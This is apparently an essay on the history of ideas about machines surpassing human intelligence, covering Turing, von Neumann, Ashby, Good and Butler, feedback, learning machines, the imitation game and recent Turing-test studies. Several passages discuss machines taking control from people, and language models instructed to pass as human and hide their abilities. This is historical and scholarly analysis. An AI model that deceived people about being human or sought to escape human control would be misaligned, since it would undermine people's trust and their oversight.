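# Turing, von Neumann, the cyberneticists and the idea of machines surpassing human intelligence

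## Who were the cyberneticists, and what were they claiming about machines?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the field in a 1948 book, and the cyberneticists were the people who worked in it or moved in its circles. They looked for principles that applied to nervous systems, gun-aiming devices and calculating machines alike. Between 1947 and 1965, some of them, along with a few mathematicians partly outside the group, also argued that machines might equal human intelligence and then exceed it.

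Five men did most of the arguing. Alan Turing (1912–1954) was the British mathematician who worked out the theory behind the digital computer. John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-American mathematician, worked at Princeton on early computers, among many other things. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist who built machines that adapted to disturbance. I. J. Good (1916–2009), a statistician, had worked under Turing in wartime codebreaking. Wiener was the fifth. They did not all make the same prediction, though later writers on the Singularity, the idea that superhuman machine intelligence will end human affairs as we know them, often cite them together as if they had. Their differences are easier to see with a little technical background.

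### Feedback

A thermostat illustrates the central idea of cybernetics. It measures a room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and turns the heater on or off according to the difference. This changes the room's temperature, which the thermostat measures again, so the result of each action helps determine the next. Engineers call this loop feedback, or negative feedback when the correction opposes the error.

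An automatic gun-aimer does the same with an angle. Suppose the barrel is 8 degrees off target, and at each step the motor corrects it by k times the remaining error. After n steps the error is 8(1 − k)ⁿ degrees. With k = 0.5 the error shrinks to 4, 2 and then 1. With k = 1.5 the barrel overshoots each time but still settles, with errors of −4, 2 and −1. If k is greater than 2, each overshoot is larger than the last (at k = 2.5 the errors are −12, 18 and −27). Feedback can also be positive, so that a change causes more change in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl. Machines that design better machines, as in Good's later argument, would be another example of positive feedback.

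*The Ratio Club* (Husbands and Holland, 2008) traces much of British cybernetics to secret wartime work on radar, gunnery control and the first digital computers. Britain did little biological research for the war effort, so most biologists learned some electronics and joined the engineers. Some biologists came to see radar sets as artificial sense organs, and engineers who worked on automatic gun-aiming began to think about sensing and acting in animals. According to Husbands and Holland, many people at the time thought the central hypothesis of cybernetics was that the nervous system is a self-correcting device that relies chiefly on negative feedback. They credit Ashby with introducing this hypothesis in 1940 and Wiener and his colleagues with reaching it independently three years later.

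If this hypothesis is right, a device made of ordinary parts can pursue a goal, which removes one reason for thinking that minds must be made of something special. It does not yet bear on whether machines could surpass human intelligence, because even a thermostat pursues a goal.

### The universal machine and the logical neuron

Digital computing had a different origin. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol the device might read, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Such a table can itself be written as a string of symbols. Turing proved that a single machine, the universal machine, can read any other machine's table from its own tape and carry out that machine's work step by step. The universal machine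 can therefore be given a new task by changing what is on its tape, without changing the machine itself.

The stored-program computer is the practical counterpart of Turing's universal machine, with a finite memory in place of the endless tape. It holds its instructions in the same memory as its data, so its operators can change its job by loading different instructions, and a running program can alter instructions, including its own. By 1949 Turing was working at Manchester University, where a team had recently built what Husbands and Holland call the world's first stored-program computer. If a universal machine can think at all, then a computer with enough speed and memory needs only the right program to do so, and the difficulty shifts to how to obtain that program.

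Warren McCulloch, an American neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician, linked logic to the brain. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they treated a nerve cell as either firing or not firing. Their idealized cell fires when a fixed number of its excitatory contacts are active at the same time, unless an inhibitory contact is also active. The only significant delay in the model is at the junctions between cells, and the wiring never changes.

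With a threshold of two, such a cell can compute different logical functions, depending on how inputs A and B connect to it. If each makes two contacts, either one is enough to set it off, and the cell computes "A or B". If each makes only one contact, both must fire, and the cell computes "A and B". If A makes two contacts and B makes an inhibitory one, the cell computes "A and not B".

McCulloch and Pitts then used these pieces to account for an illusion. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels warmth; if it stays there longer, the person feels only cold, with no warmth beforehand. Their net has one receptor for heat, one for cold, and two further cells that represent the two sensations. The "warm" cell fires at time t if the heat receptor fired at t − 1, or if the cold receptor fired at t − 3 but not at t − 2. The "cold" cell fires at time t if the cold receptor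 fired at both t − 2 and t − 1. The net needs only two intermediate cells, which do little more than delay a signal by one step and compare it with the next.

McCulloch and Pitts proved more generally that a suitable net exists for any condition that can be stated with "and", "or" and "not" about a limited stretch of the past, provided the condition does not require a cell to fire when nothing has stimulated the net. This is a strong result, but it applies only once someone has described the condition in these terms, and nobody in 1943 could write such a description of, say, understanding a joke. McCulloch and Pitts also wrote that real learning makes lasting changes to the nervous system, and that a fixed net that behaves in the same way is formally equivalent to the learning brain but is not a factual explanation of it.

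### Who met whom

Turing was at Princeton from 1936 to 1938, and Husbands and Holland mention a year there in which he worked with von Neumann. Turing's theory influenced von Neumann, whether or not the contact did. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, recounts that von Neumann started from Turing's universal machine when he designed machines that build other machines in the late 1940s.

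The Macy conferences were the American cyberneticists' main forum, a series of ten meetings that began in New York on 8 March 1946 and ended in 1953. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation funded them and McCulloch chaired them. The first was titled "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems", because Wiener had not yet settled on the word "cybernetics". *Rezumat Conferinte Macy*, a Romanian digest of the series, lists Wiener, von Neumann and Pitts in the core group, along with the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books found the transcripts full of infighting and confusion, but still exciting. The science magazine Cosmos reports, at second hand, that the organizers invited Turing to the first meeting but he could not come. According to the University of Illinois Archives, Ashby attended the ninth conference,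 in 1952, at McCulloch's invitation and demonstrated one of his machines.

The neurologist John Bates founded the Ratio Club in London in 1949, in a basement room of the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases. It was a dining club for people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". Bates barred professors, in case they inhibited discussion. Ashby was a member from the start. Turing joined after the first meeting, when two of the biologists' circle proposed him, saying that the club needed a mathematician to keep the biologists in order. In December 1950 he spoke on "Educating a Digital Computer". Good attended that talk as a guest and became the twenty-first and last member. Wiener accepted at least one invitation but seems never to have attended a meeting. He and Turing had already talked in the spring of 1947, during Wiener's three weeks in England. The club met regularly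 until 1955 and once more in 1958.

The two groups differed in influence and interests. In *The origins of British cybernetics*, Holland and Husbands (2011) contrast the Macy conferences, whose published transcripts were widely influential, with the club, whose influence came through its members' own careers, mostly in biology and brain science.

Turing and von Neumann both took part in cybernetics, but neither got his main ideas there. By attendance, von Neumann has the better claim to be called a cyberneticist, since he sat in the Macy core group from the first meeting. Husbands and Holland place him with Wiener among the mathematicians and engineers who gave the American group its character. Turing was a full member of the Ratio Club and a memorable speaker, and Wiener acknowledged him in *Cybernetics*. But the universal machine is twelve years older than Wiener's book and owes nothing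 to the theory of feedback. The label was also loose, so a person could belong to some of what it covered and not the rest. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review of the historian Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* in Issues in Science and Technology, described cybernetics as a field of study, a worldview, a buzzword, a fad and a theory of automation all at once.

Most members of the Ratio Club seem to have wanted to explain brains, while a few pursued the question of superior machines as a sideline, largely elsewhere. In May 1950 Ashby circulated 28 topics for the club to discuss, which Husbands and Holland reprint. They included whether noise plays a part in brain function, how far machines of the day could imitate the phenomena of life, and how one might reorganize the Civil Service on cybernetic lines. None of the 28 concerned whether machines might come to outdo people.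 The list is weak evidence of what members said in conversation, and Turing's talk that December must have come near that question.

### Butler's machines

The idea that machines might displace people was much older than this work. Turing mentioned the English writer Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* when he raised the idea in 1951, and Wiener also referred to Butler. In June 1863, while living in New Zealand, Butler sent a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* to the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, and signed it "Cellarius". Darwin's *Origin of Species* had been published less than four years earlier.

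Cellarius begins the letter by observing that machinery had advanced very quickly, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, while animals and plants had barely changed. He proposes to regard machines as a new kingdom of life, after the vegetable and the animal. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so usefulness to people plays the role in this kingdom that natural selection plays in the others. People also keep adding to the machines' power to regulate themselves, which "will be to them what intellect has been to the human race". He concludes that, over ages, this process will make humans the inferior race.

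Cellarius anticipates the objection that machines cannot breed. For now they depend on people to make and mend them, and he thinks this gives them a reason to treat people well, much as a farmer looks after his cattle. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off. Meanwhile, more people every day spend their lives tending machines. Yet Cellarius then demands that people destroy every machine at once, and says that if this is impossible, their servitude has already begun.

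Cellarius was right that machines changed far faster than animals, as they still do. But rapid improvement leads to supremacy only if the thing that improves is what confers supremacy, and Cellarius supports that step only with the comparison between self-regulation and intellect, which leaves a large gap in the argument. The observation about dependence does not need that comparison, because people can lose their freedom of action even to quite stupid machines if they can no longer do without them.

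It is unclear how seriously Butler meant the argument. He later recalled, in the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of *Erewhon*, that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. In the novel, published in 1872, a scholar in an invented country makes the argument and persuades his people to abolish their machinery. Some reviewers took these chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition (1872), professed the deepest admiration for Darwin, and hinted that his real target was a different book, which he declined to name, and its "specious misuse of analogy". If that is right, he partly meant the analogy to be a bad one. He also put into the novel a second newspaper article, in which he had looked at machines from another angle. It is doubtful that he believed machines would take over, although he set out that view more clearly than anyone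 before him.

### Five claims and three attitudes

Later accounts tend to run together five claims about machines that a careful reader can hold or reject separately.

Parity is the claim that machines can match people in intellectual work. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist whose 1943 book many Ratio Club members admired, held something close to this view but went no further. Husbands and Holland report that he saw no reason in principle why a man-made device could not have memory and the power of recognition, but thought the flexibility of human thought was unparalleled.

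A stronger claim is that machines can surpass human intelligence, doing better than even the ablest people. Someone might accept this and still reject Good's claim of an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway rise in intelligence. Whether that happens depends on how large each improvement is compared with the one before. If each generation of machines designs the next, but each improvement is half the size of the last, gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20, however long the series runs. The machines might become much more intelligent than any human and still level off.

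Loss of control, meaning that people would stop directing what the machines do, is a separate claim. An intelligence explosion could in principle take place among machines that only answer questions, while people decide what to do with the answers. That arrangement might not last, but whether it did would depend on institutions and the machines' aims as much as on their intelligence. In one of the 1951 talks that Gonçalves (2023) quotes in *Irony with a Point*, Turing said that people might keep cleverer machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel greatly humbled.

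In the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's report of a conversation with von Neumann, "singularity" means a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Since the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up the word, it has meant such a point brought about by superhuman intelligence. Butler's letter shows how people could lose control to machines without any such point. His machines gain the upper hand gradually, over ages, and people live on under them in comfort.

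A second confusion comes from the word "endorse". When a later writer says that one of the pioneers endorsed the idea of superintelligent machines, this may mean that he thought them possible, forecast them, or welcomed them. Von Neumann worked out a logical design for a machine that could build others more complex than itself. He was arguing that such a machine was possible, not forecasting that anyone would build one, and that sort of complexity is in any case some distance from a superior mind. Cellarius is certain that machines will rule and wants a war to prevent it, but Butler, who invented Cellarius, may have shared neither view.

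## How did Turing think a machine could come to outdo people?

Turing thought that if a machine ever outdid people, it would do so by learning. His universal machine had reduced the problem to finding the right program, and between 1947 and 1951 he looked for ways to get that program without writing all of it. He set out his ideas in a lecture, a report, a paper and a radio talk, but only the paper was published in his lifetime. According to The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, a website on his life and work, the paper makes most sense as the successor to the lecture and the report, which contain more of the technical detail.

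### A machine that alters its own instructions

Turing's *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* was a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer he had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory but which had not yet been built. Near the end, Turing took up the complaint that computing machines can only do what people instruct them to do. He agreed that people had so far used them only in this way, but asked whether they always had to be used like this.

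A stored-program computer like the ACE can do arithmetic on its own instructions. In a small example Turing gave, the machine finds 1/a by starting from a guess u and repeatedly replacing it with u(2 − au). For a = 4 and a first guess of 0.2, this gives 0.24 and then 0.2496, while the shortfall 1 − au drops from 0.2 to 0.04 to 0.0016. On each round the machine also adds a number to one of its instructions. While the shortfall is large, that number is 0 and the instruction sends the machine round again. Once the shortfall is small enough, the number is 1 and the altered instruction takes the machine out of the loop.

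The programmer has planned that alteration in advance, but Turing also imagined alterations that nobody had planned. He supposed that the initial instruction tables (his term for programs) could modify themselves when good reason arose. After a while they might have changed out of all recognition, and the machine might still be getting the desired results, but much more efficiently. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who owes a good deal to a teacher but even more to his own efforts, and he felt obliged to call it intelligent. He did not say how it would tell a good alteration from a bad one. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and said that self-alteration provided a mechanism for this but "does not get us very far".

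He also expected the ACE to take over the work of the people around it. Its "servants" would feed it cards and repair it, until mechanical limbs and sense organs replaced them. Its "masters" would write its instruction tables, but once a technique had become routine, someone could write tables that let the computer do that work itself. Turing thought the masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". Still, he expected little of the machine's own contribution and claimed at most parity with people, asking why we should expect more of a machine when no man adds very much to the body of knowledge.

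### Training an unorganised machine

In his 1948 report for the laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing first tried to explain how the learning would work. He started with what he called unorganised machines, whose parts or rules are largely random at first. In *The Essential Turing*, the philosopher Jack Copeland (2004) quotes Turing's suggestion that an infant's cortex is such a machine, and that "suitable interfering training" can organise it.

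One design had a table of rules full of blanks, and two extra inputs for pleasure and pain. When the machine reached a blank, it made a random provisional entry and acted on it. A pain signal erased all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal made them permanent.

Feedback of this kind can save a great deal of work. If a table has 20 blanks, each with two possible entries and only one of them right, a teacher who could judge only the completed table would have to wait for about a million random tables, on average, before the right one turned up (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). If the teacher could judge each entry as the machine made it, about 40 signals would be enough, since each blank takes two tries on average. Real lessons fall between these cases, because a pupil's mistake rarely shows which of several recent choices caused it.

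Turing tried this out on a "paper machine", working through the rules by hand. Copeland reports that Turing managed to organise one into a universal machine, but admitted that his technique was not much like how anyone would teach a child. Copeland thinks Turing meant this experiment when he wrote, two years later, that he had taught a child machine a few things by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success.

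### Why teach instead of program?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave a numerical reason for teaching a machine rather than writing its whole program by hand. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, about half the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, to imitate a person in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate one person would need some 2,700 years to fill the storage. Turing estimated that sixty people could do it in about fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", and remarked that some faster method seemed desirable.

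The faster method was to write a program for a child's mind and educate it. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. If the child program needed a hundredth of the digits, for example, the same sixty people could write it in under six months. Educating it would then take about as much work as educating a human child. The saving depends entirely on the child program being small, and Turing gave no evidence that it would be.

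Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to correct it, instead of relying on random mutations.

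He also saw that a teacher could not rely on rewards and punishments alone. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, each one conveys at most the answer to a yes-or-no question. A child who had to discover the text of "Casabianca", a poem that schoolchildren recited, by guessing and taking a blow for every wrong guess would end up very sore. At one signal a second, day and night, conveying his 10⁹ digits this way would take almost 32 years, which is not much better than the sixty programmers. So the machine also needed what he called "unemotional" channels, through which it could take in statements and orders in some language. Suppose it has accepted that everything the teacher says is true, and the teacher says, "Do your homework now." The machine infers that the order is well established, and it is built to act on any well-established order.

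Turing also recommended a random element, since learning is a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, 52 and so on, or pick numbers at random. The orderly search is faster in this example, reaching the only answer, 81, on the 31st try, while random picks with repetition take 149 tries on average. Turing preferred chance for learning because he thought a learner's problem probably has very many satisfactory solutions, and an orderly search may first have to get through an enormous stretch with none.

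Turing added that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. This made the old complaint that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do seem strange to him.

### Two keys and a random tape

Turing (1951) gives the fullest sketch of how the learning machine would work in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. The machine would play chess, Go and perhaps bridge, and would converse through a typewriter. Its memory would list, in chronological order, every statement it had made or received and every move and card it had played. It would also keep "indexes of experiences". One might give the times each word had occurred, and another might record patterns of pieces on parts of the Go board.

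When the machine had to choose, it would look up features of the present situation in its indexes, find what it had done in similar cases, and check whether the outcome had been good or bad. If the evidence conflicted, Turing would at first have the machine follow a crude rule, such as doing whatever had the most votes in its favour. Much later in its education, the machine would probably investigate how to weigh such evidence and arrive at a more sophisticated rule of its own.

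To give the machine an idea of a good outcome, Turing proposed that its teacher have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would come to treat other things as desirable or undesirable because they had often accompanied one key or the other. Eventually, the teacher could show signs of anger instead of using the pain key. Turing wanted the teacher to be a competent schoolmaster who knew nothing about the machine's insides, because someone who did might use the lessons to build a structure planned in advance. He thought that was almost as bad as hiding a man in the machine.

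He also gave each machine a tape of random 0s and 1s to use in its choices, and pointed out that an experimenter could fake some of the digits. If the experimenter dictates ten two-way choices this way, a machine with a truly random tape has a ½ chance of matching each one, and so a 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of matching all ten. If the machine with the faked digits turns out well, about one in 1,024 machines with random tapes should do at least as well. Faking the digits therefore only saves the experimenter the trouble of raising a large batch and picking the best. But this justification weakens quickly as the number of faked choices grows. With 20, the batch would have to contain about a million machines, and with 30, about a billion.

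### Is a fallible machine exempt from Gödel's theorem?

The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent and sufficiently powerful system of mathematical rules contains statements that cannot be proved or disproved within it. Turing proved a related result about machines, and some people took these results to show that no machine could equal a mathematician.

His version is easier to follow. Suppose someone claims that a machine D can tell, from the description of any machine, whether that machine will ever answer "Yes". We build another machine, C, which gives D a description of C and then does the opposite of what D predicts. If D answers "Yes, it will", C never answers. If D answers "No, it never will", C answers "Yes". Either reply is wrong, so D can avoid error only by never replying.

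The objection that a human onlooker can do better holds only if the onlooker knows that D never makes a mistake. The onlooker sees that D cannot reply without error, concludes that D will stay silent, and infers that C, which is waiting for D, will never answer "Yes". D cannot say this itself. But if D is fallible, it might say "No" tomorrow, and C would then answer "Yes" and prove the onlooker wrong.

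Turing's main reply was that a machine could be intelligent if it was allowed to make mistakes. In his 1947 lecture he asked for "fair play" for machines, since we excuse a mathematician's blunders when he is trying out a new technique but do not excuse a machine's. He argued that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, but that the theorems about the limits of machines do not restrict how intelligent a fallible machine can be. In the 1950 paper he added that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits, and that a person who catches out one machine has beaten only that one, since other machines might be cleverer still.

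The reply defeats the objection as it stands, but gives no reason to think that anyone could build the machine Turing needed, one that is right far more often than wrong and sometimes finds a new method. Making mistakes does not make a machine intelligent. Turing observed in 1951 that a machine that sooner or later makes every possible statement would be worthless, because it would produce falsehoods about as often as truths. In the same talk he conceded more than he had the year before, saying that for any machine there must be cases in which it fails to answer and "a mathematician would be able to".

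A defender of the objection could also reply that mathematicians correct their errors, so a machine might be compared only with their settled conclusions. The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, used Gödel's theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. For the argument to work on settled conclusions, people would have to know that these never contain an error, whatever methods they might one day accept. I do not see how anyone could know this. Turing remarked that the claim that people escape such limits had only been stated "without any sort of proof", and that still seems fair.

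Copeland suggests that Turing's real answer was learning. Each time the machine learns a better method, it becomes in effect a different machine, which may be able to answer the question the old one could not. This works if the new methods come from a teacher. If the machine finds them by following a fixed learning rule, the rule and all its later stages together make up one larger machine, which has its own unanswerable question. Turing accepted in 1950 that a learning machine's most basic rules do not change. But mathematicians need teachers too, so the machine's need for one gives them no advantage over it.

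### Chain reactions of ideas

In the 1950 paper, Turing answered Ada Lovelace, who had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could not originate anything. His answer compared a mind to an atomic pile, as people then called a nuclear reactor, and later readers can easily mistake this for an early description of an intelligence explosion. Turing wrote that an idea put into an ordinary machine is like a neutron entering a pile below critical size, where it causes a disturbance that dies away. Above critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were subcritical, since an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion were supercritical, and in these one idea might lead to a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

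Suppose each idea sets off m further ideas on average. The expected total, including the first idea, is then 1 + m + m² + …, which comes to 2 if m is 0.5 and 10 if m is 0.9. If m is 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth round of further ideas alone contains about 117.

In Turing's comparison, the mind produces more ideas but does not itself change, so m stays the same. In a true self-improvement loop, the ideas would also change the mind that produces them. Suppose m starts at 0.9 and the results of each chain of ideas allow the machine to raise its own m by 0.02. Successive chains then contain 10, 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 ideas, and the next has no limit, because the subcritical mind has made itself supercritical. Turing described nothing like this, and his own example is a reason not to read it into the comparison. He thought that some people were already supercritical, and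 they produce theories without becoming ever more intelligent. He also put little weight on the comparison, calling it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

Turing came closer to describing self-improvement elsewhere in the same paper, where he wrote that a machine might help to make up its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. He called these possibilities of the near future. In his 1951 talk, he described a machine that works out better rules for making choices, and he ended by saying that machines could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. But no machine in these texts designs its successor, and Turing never argues that an improved machine would be better at making the next improvement. Human experimenters redesign the child machine,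 whereas Good's later argument depends on the machine doing that work.

In these texts, Turing explained how machines might equal people but only began to explain how they might surpass them. A machine that learns, does not die and runs faster than nerve cells could well overtake its teachers, but he never worked out how far or how fast.

### The imitation game and the dated forecasts

Turing began the 1950 paper by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper the machine's opponent is a man, and most people now think of the game, or Turing test, as a contest between a machine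 and a person of either sex.

Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy as saying that Turing meant the paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as propaganda. Copeland also argues that the game was never a definition of thinking, because Turing allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose. Success would still be enough to show thinking.

In 1956 the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that a machine could in principle win the game without thinking, by looking up its replies in a table of every possible conversation. Even for exchanges of 500 characters drawn from 30 symbols, the table would need about 10⁷³⁸ entries, so no one could ever build it. If the game is only a practical test for machines that people might actually build, as Copeland believes, the objection does little to weaken it.

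His forecasts seem at first to contradict each other, because they concern different things:

| Source | Forecast | Date | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 paper | After five minutes, an average interrogator has no more than a 70 per cent chance of a right identification | In about fifty years | Parity, in a short conversation |
| The same paper | People can speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them | End of the century | A change in language and opinion |
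| Turing, BBC talk, May 1951 | It is extremely difficult to guess whether typed answers come from a man or a machine | End of the century | Parity, in an oral-style examination |
| The same talk | Machines become more intelligent than people, if they ever do | "Within the next millennium" | Surpassing |
| BBC discussion, January 1952 | A machine stands a chance in the game with no questions barred | At least a hundred years | Parity, by a stricter standard |

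Turing gave the last figure in reply to Max Newman, a mathematician at Manchester, who had suggested that such a match was a long time off. He may have become more cautious since predicting fifty years in 1950, but the earlier prediction was also for a much easier test. The machine had to fool an average person three times in ten after five minutes, rather than hold out against any question an examiner could think of. For machines surpassing people, he gave only an outer limit of a thousand years, if it happened at all. In the 1951 lecture he added that machines would not take long to outstrip us once machine thinking had started, but he gave no date for the start.

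### How did the 1950 forecast fare?

No machine had met Turing's mark by 2000. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first strong evidence that a machine could meet it in the three-party game. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages per game.

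Two of the systems, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, played under two sets of instructions. The minimal set consisted of an instruction to convince the interrogator that the system was human, along with some background facts. The other set added a persona, a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as baselines. Jones and Bergen reported the percentage of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human. Subtracting that figure from 100 gives the percentage of correct identifications, which Turing had predicted would be no higher than 70.

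| System | Taken for the human, all games (%) | Right identifications, students (%) | Right identifications, Prolific (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | 30.8 | 24.5 |
| Llama with persona | 56 | 54.6 | 35.3 |
| Llama, minimal instructions | 38 | 73.6 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36 | 72.3 | 57.9 |
| ELIZA | 23 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21 | 83.3 | 74.6 |

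Both systems with the persona were well under Turing's ceiling in both groups, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times in four. The forecast came true about 25 years late. Turing also underestimated the memory needed, at least for this method. Llama has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which even at one binary digit each would take up about 400 times his 10⁹ binary digits. But he was right that people would get such a program mainly by training it.

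His ceiling now looks fairly easy for a machine to meet. Among the Prolific participants, even ELIZA missed it by less than three percentage points, and with only 73 games the gap could easily be due to chance. Jones and Bergen found that many people who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, and relied much more on small talk and style. A witness's ignorance was among the better clues that it was human, and the successful persona included an instruction not to pretend to wide knowledge. Turing had foreseen something like this when he wrote that a machine would have to put deliberate mistakes into its arithmetic. Because a machine has to hide its superior abilities to win the game, even a perfect score would not be evidence that it surpassed people.

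The time limit matters as well. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) ran the three-player game with GPT-4 and no time limit, using a man imitating a woman as the benchmark, as Turing had proposed. Only one participant misidentified the model. People took more than five minutes over both versions of the game, and Temtsin concluded that claims that a model had passed the test were premature. GPT-4 is older than GPT-4.5, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results was due to time. The result does not conflict with Turing's 1950 forecast, which was for five minutes of questioning. It is more relevant to his original criterion and to the harder contest he discussed in 1952.

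Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, made the task harder in another way, by asking a machine to imitate a particular person to people who knew that person. They gave a language model ten years of one researcher's messages and let the researcher's friends and colleagues question it for up to ten minutes. Interrogators preferred the machine's imitation to a human friend's in 7 of 10 rounds, but picked the real researcher over the machine in 13 of 20. Random guessing would produce splits at least that uneven about a third and a quarter of the time, respectively, so the study leaves open whether the machine can imitate someone better than a friend can.

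## Did Turing mean it when he said machines would take control?

Turing ended two radio talks in 1951 by asking what would happen if machines became cleverer than people. In one, he expected the machines "to take control". In the other, he said people would feel humbled, and left open who would be in charge. Both passages contain jokes, and scholars disagree about how much of what he said was serious.

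### The two passages

Turing's remark about control is in the last sentence of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. After describing his learning machine, he asks his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that such machines are a genuine possibility, and to consider the consequences of building them. He expects great opposition, unless people have become much more tolerant since Galileo's day. Intellectuals would object for fear of losing their jobs, but he thinks they would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do keeping up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits on one another. He concludes that at some stage we should "therefore" have to expect them to take control, in the way mentioned in Butler's *Erewhon*.

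The words "for the sake of argument" make all of this conditional, but Turing already believed the condition. Earlier in the same talk he had contended that people could build machines that would simulate the human mind very closely, and he was now asking sceptical listeners to assume this for the moment.

His "therefore" is harder to defend. Speed, freedom from death and conversation might make machines cleverer than people, but that does not explain how they would take control, and the cleverest people are seldom in charge of everyone else. Perhaps Turing meant *Erewhon* to supply the missing step, since Butler's machines gain control because people depend on them. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of the book in his late teens, and he listed its three chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper. But he did not spell out Butler's argument in the talk, so his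 forecast that machines would take control rests largely on a literary reference.

The printed versions of the talk differ slightly. Copeland's 2004 edition has the intellectuals "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", a phrase that someone copied by hand from Turing's own typescript on to the typist's. A journal published a differently worded text in 1996. The difference matters little for the question of control, although the phrase in Copeland's edition sharpens the joke about the intellectuals by making them interpreters of the machines.

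Turing gave his talk *Can digital computers think?* on 15 May 1951 on the Third Programme, the BBC's most intellectual radio service. It was the third of five talks by British computer pioneers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) gives an estimate of about 90,000 listeners for a Third Programme broadcast two years earlier. No recording of Turing's talk survives, but the BBC's transcript does.

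In the passage, which Gonçalves quotes at length, Turing says that a thinking machine might turn out to be cleverer than people, "and then where should we be?" In his view, people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they managed to stay in charge of such machines, perhaps by switching off the power at well-chosen times. He adds that pigs or rats might also supersede us. Hardly anyone disputes this in theory, he says, but nobody worries about it, because we have lived with these animals for so long without their becoming much more intelligent. If it ever happens, it will not be for several million years. Turing's outer limit for machines is a thousand years, which makes the danger from them several thousand times closer. He calls it "remote but not astronomically remote" and says that it can certainly give us anxiety.

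Turing introduced the remark about the power switch with "even if", so he was not offering the switch as a safeguard, though people often quote the remark that way. His point was that people would feel humbled whether or not they kept control, so he did not need to decide whether the switch would work. The May talk is therefore about machines surpassing people, and he forecast that people would lose control only in the other talk.

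Later writers can easily merge the two talks. *Mocking AI Panic* (Proudfoot, 2015) quotes the forecast of a millennium from the May talk, then uses the words "And then, he said" to introduce the sentence about control from the other talk, giving the takeover a date that Turing did not.

### Earlier versions of the same remarks

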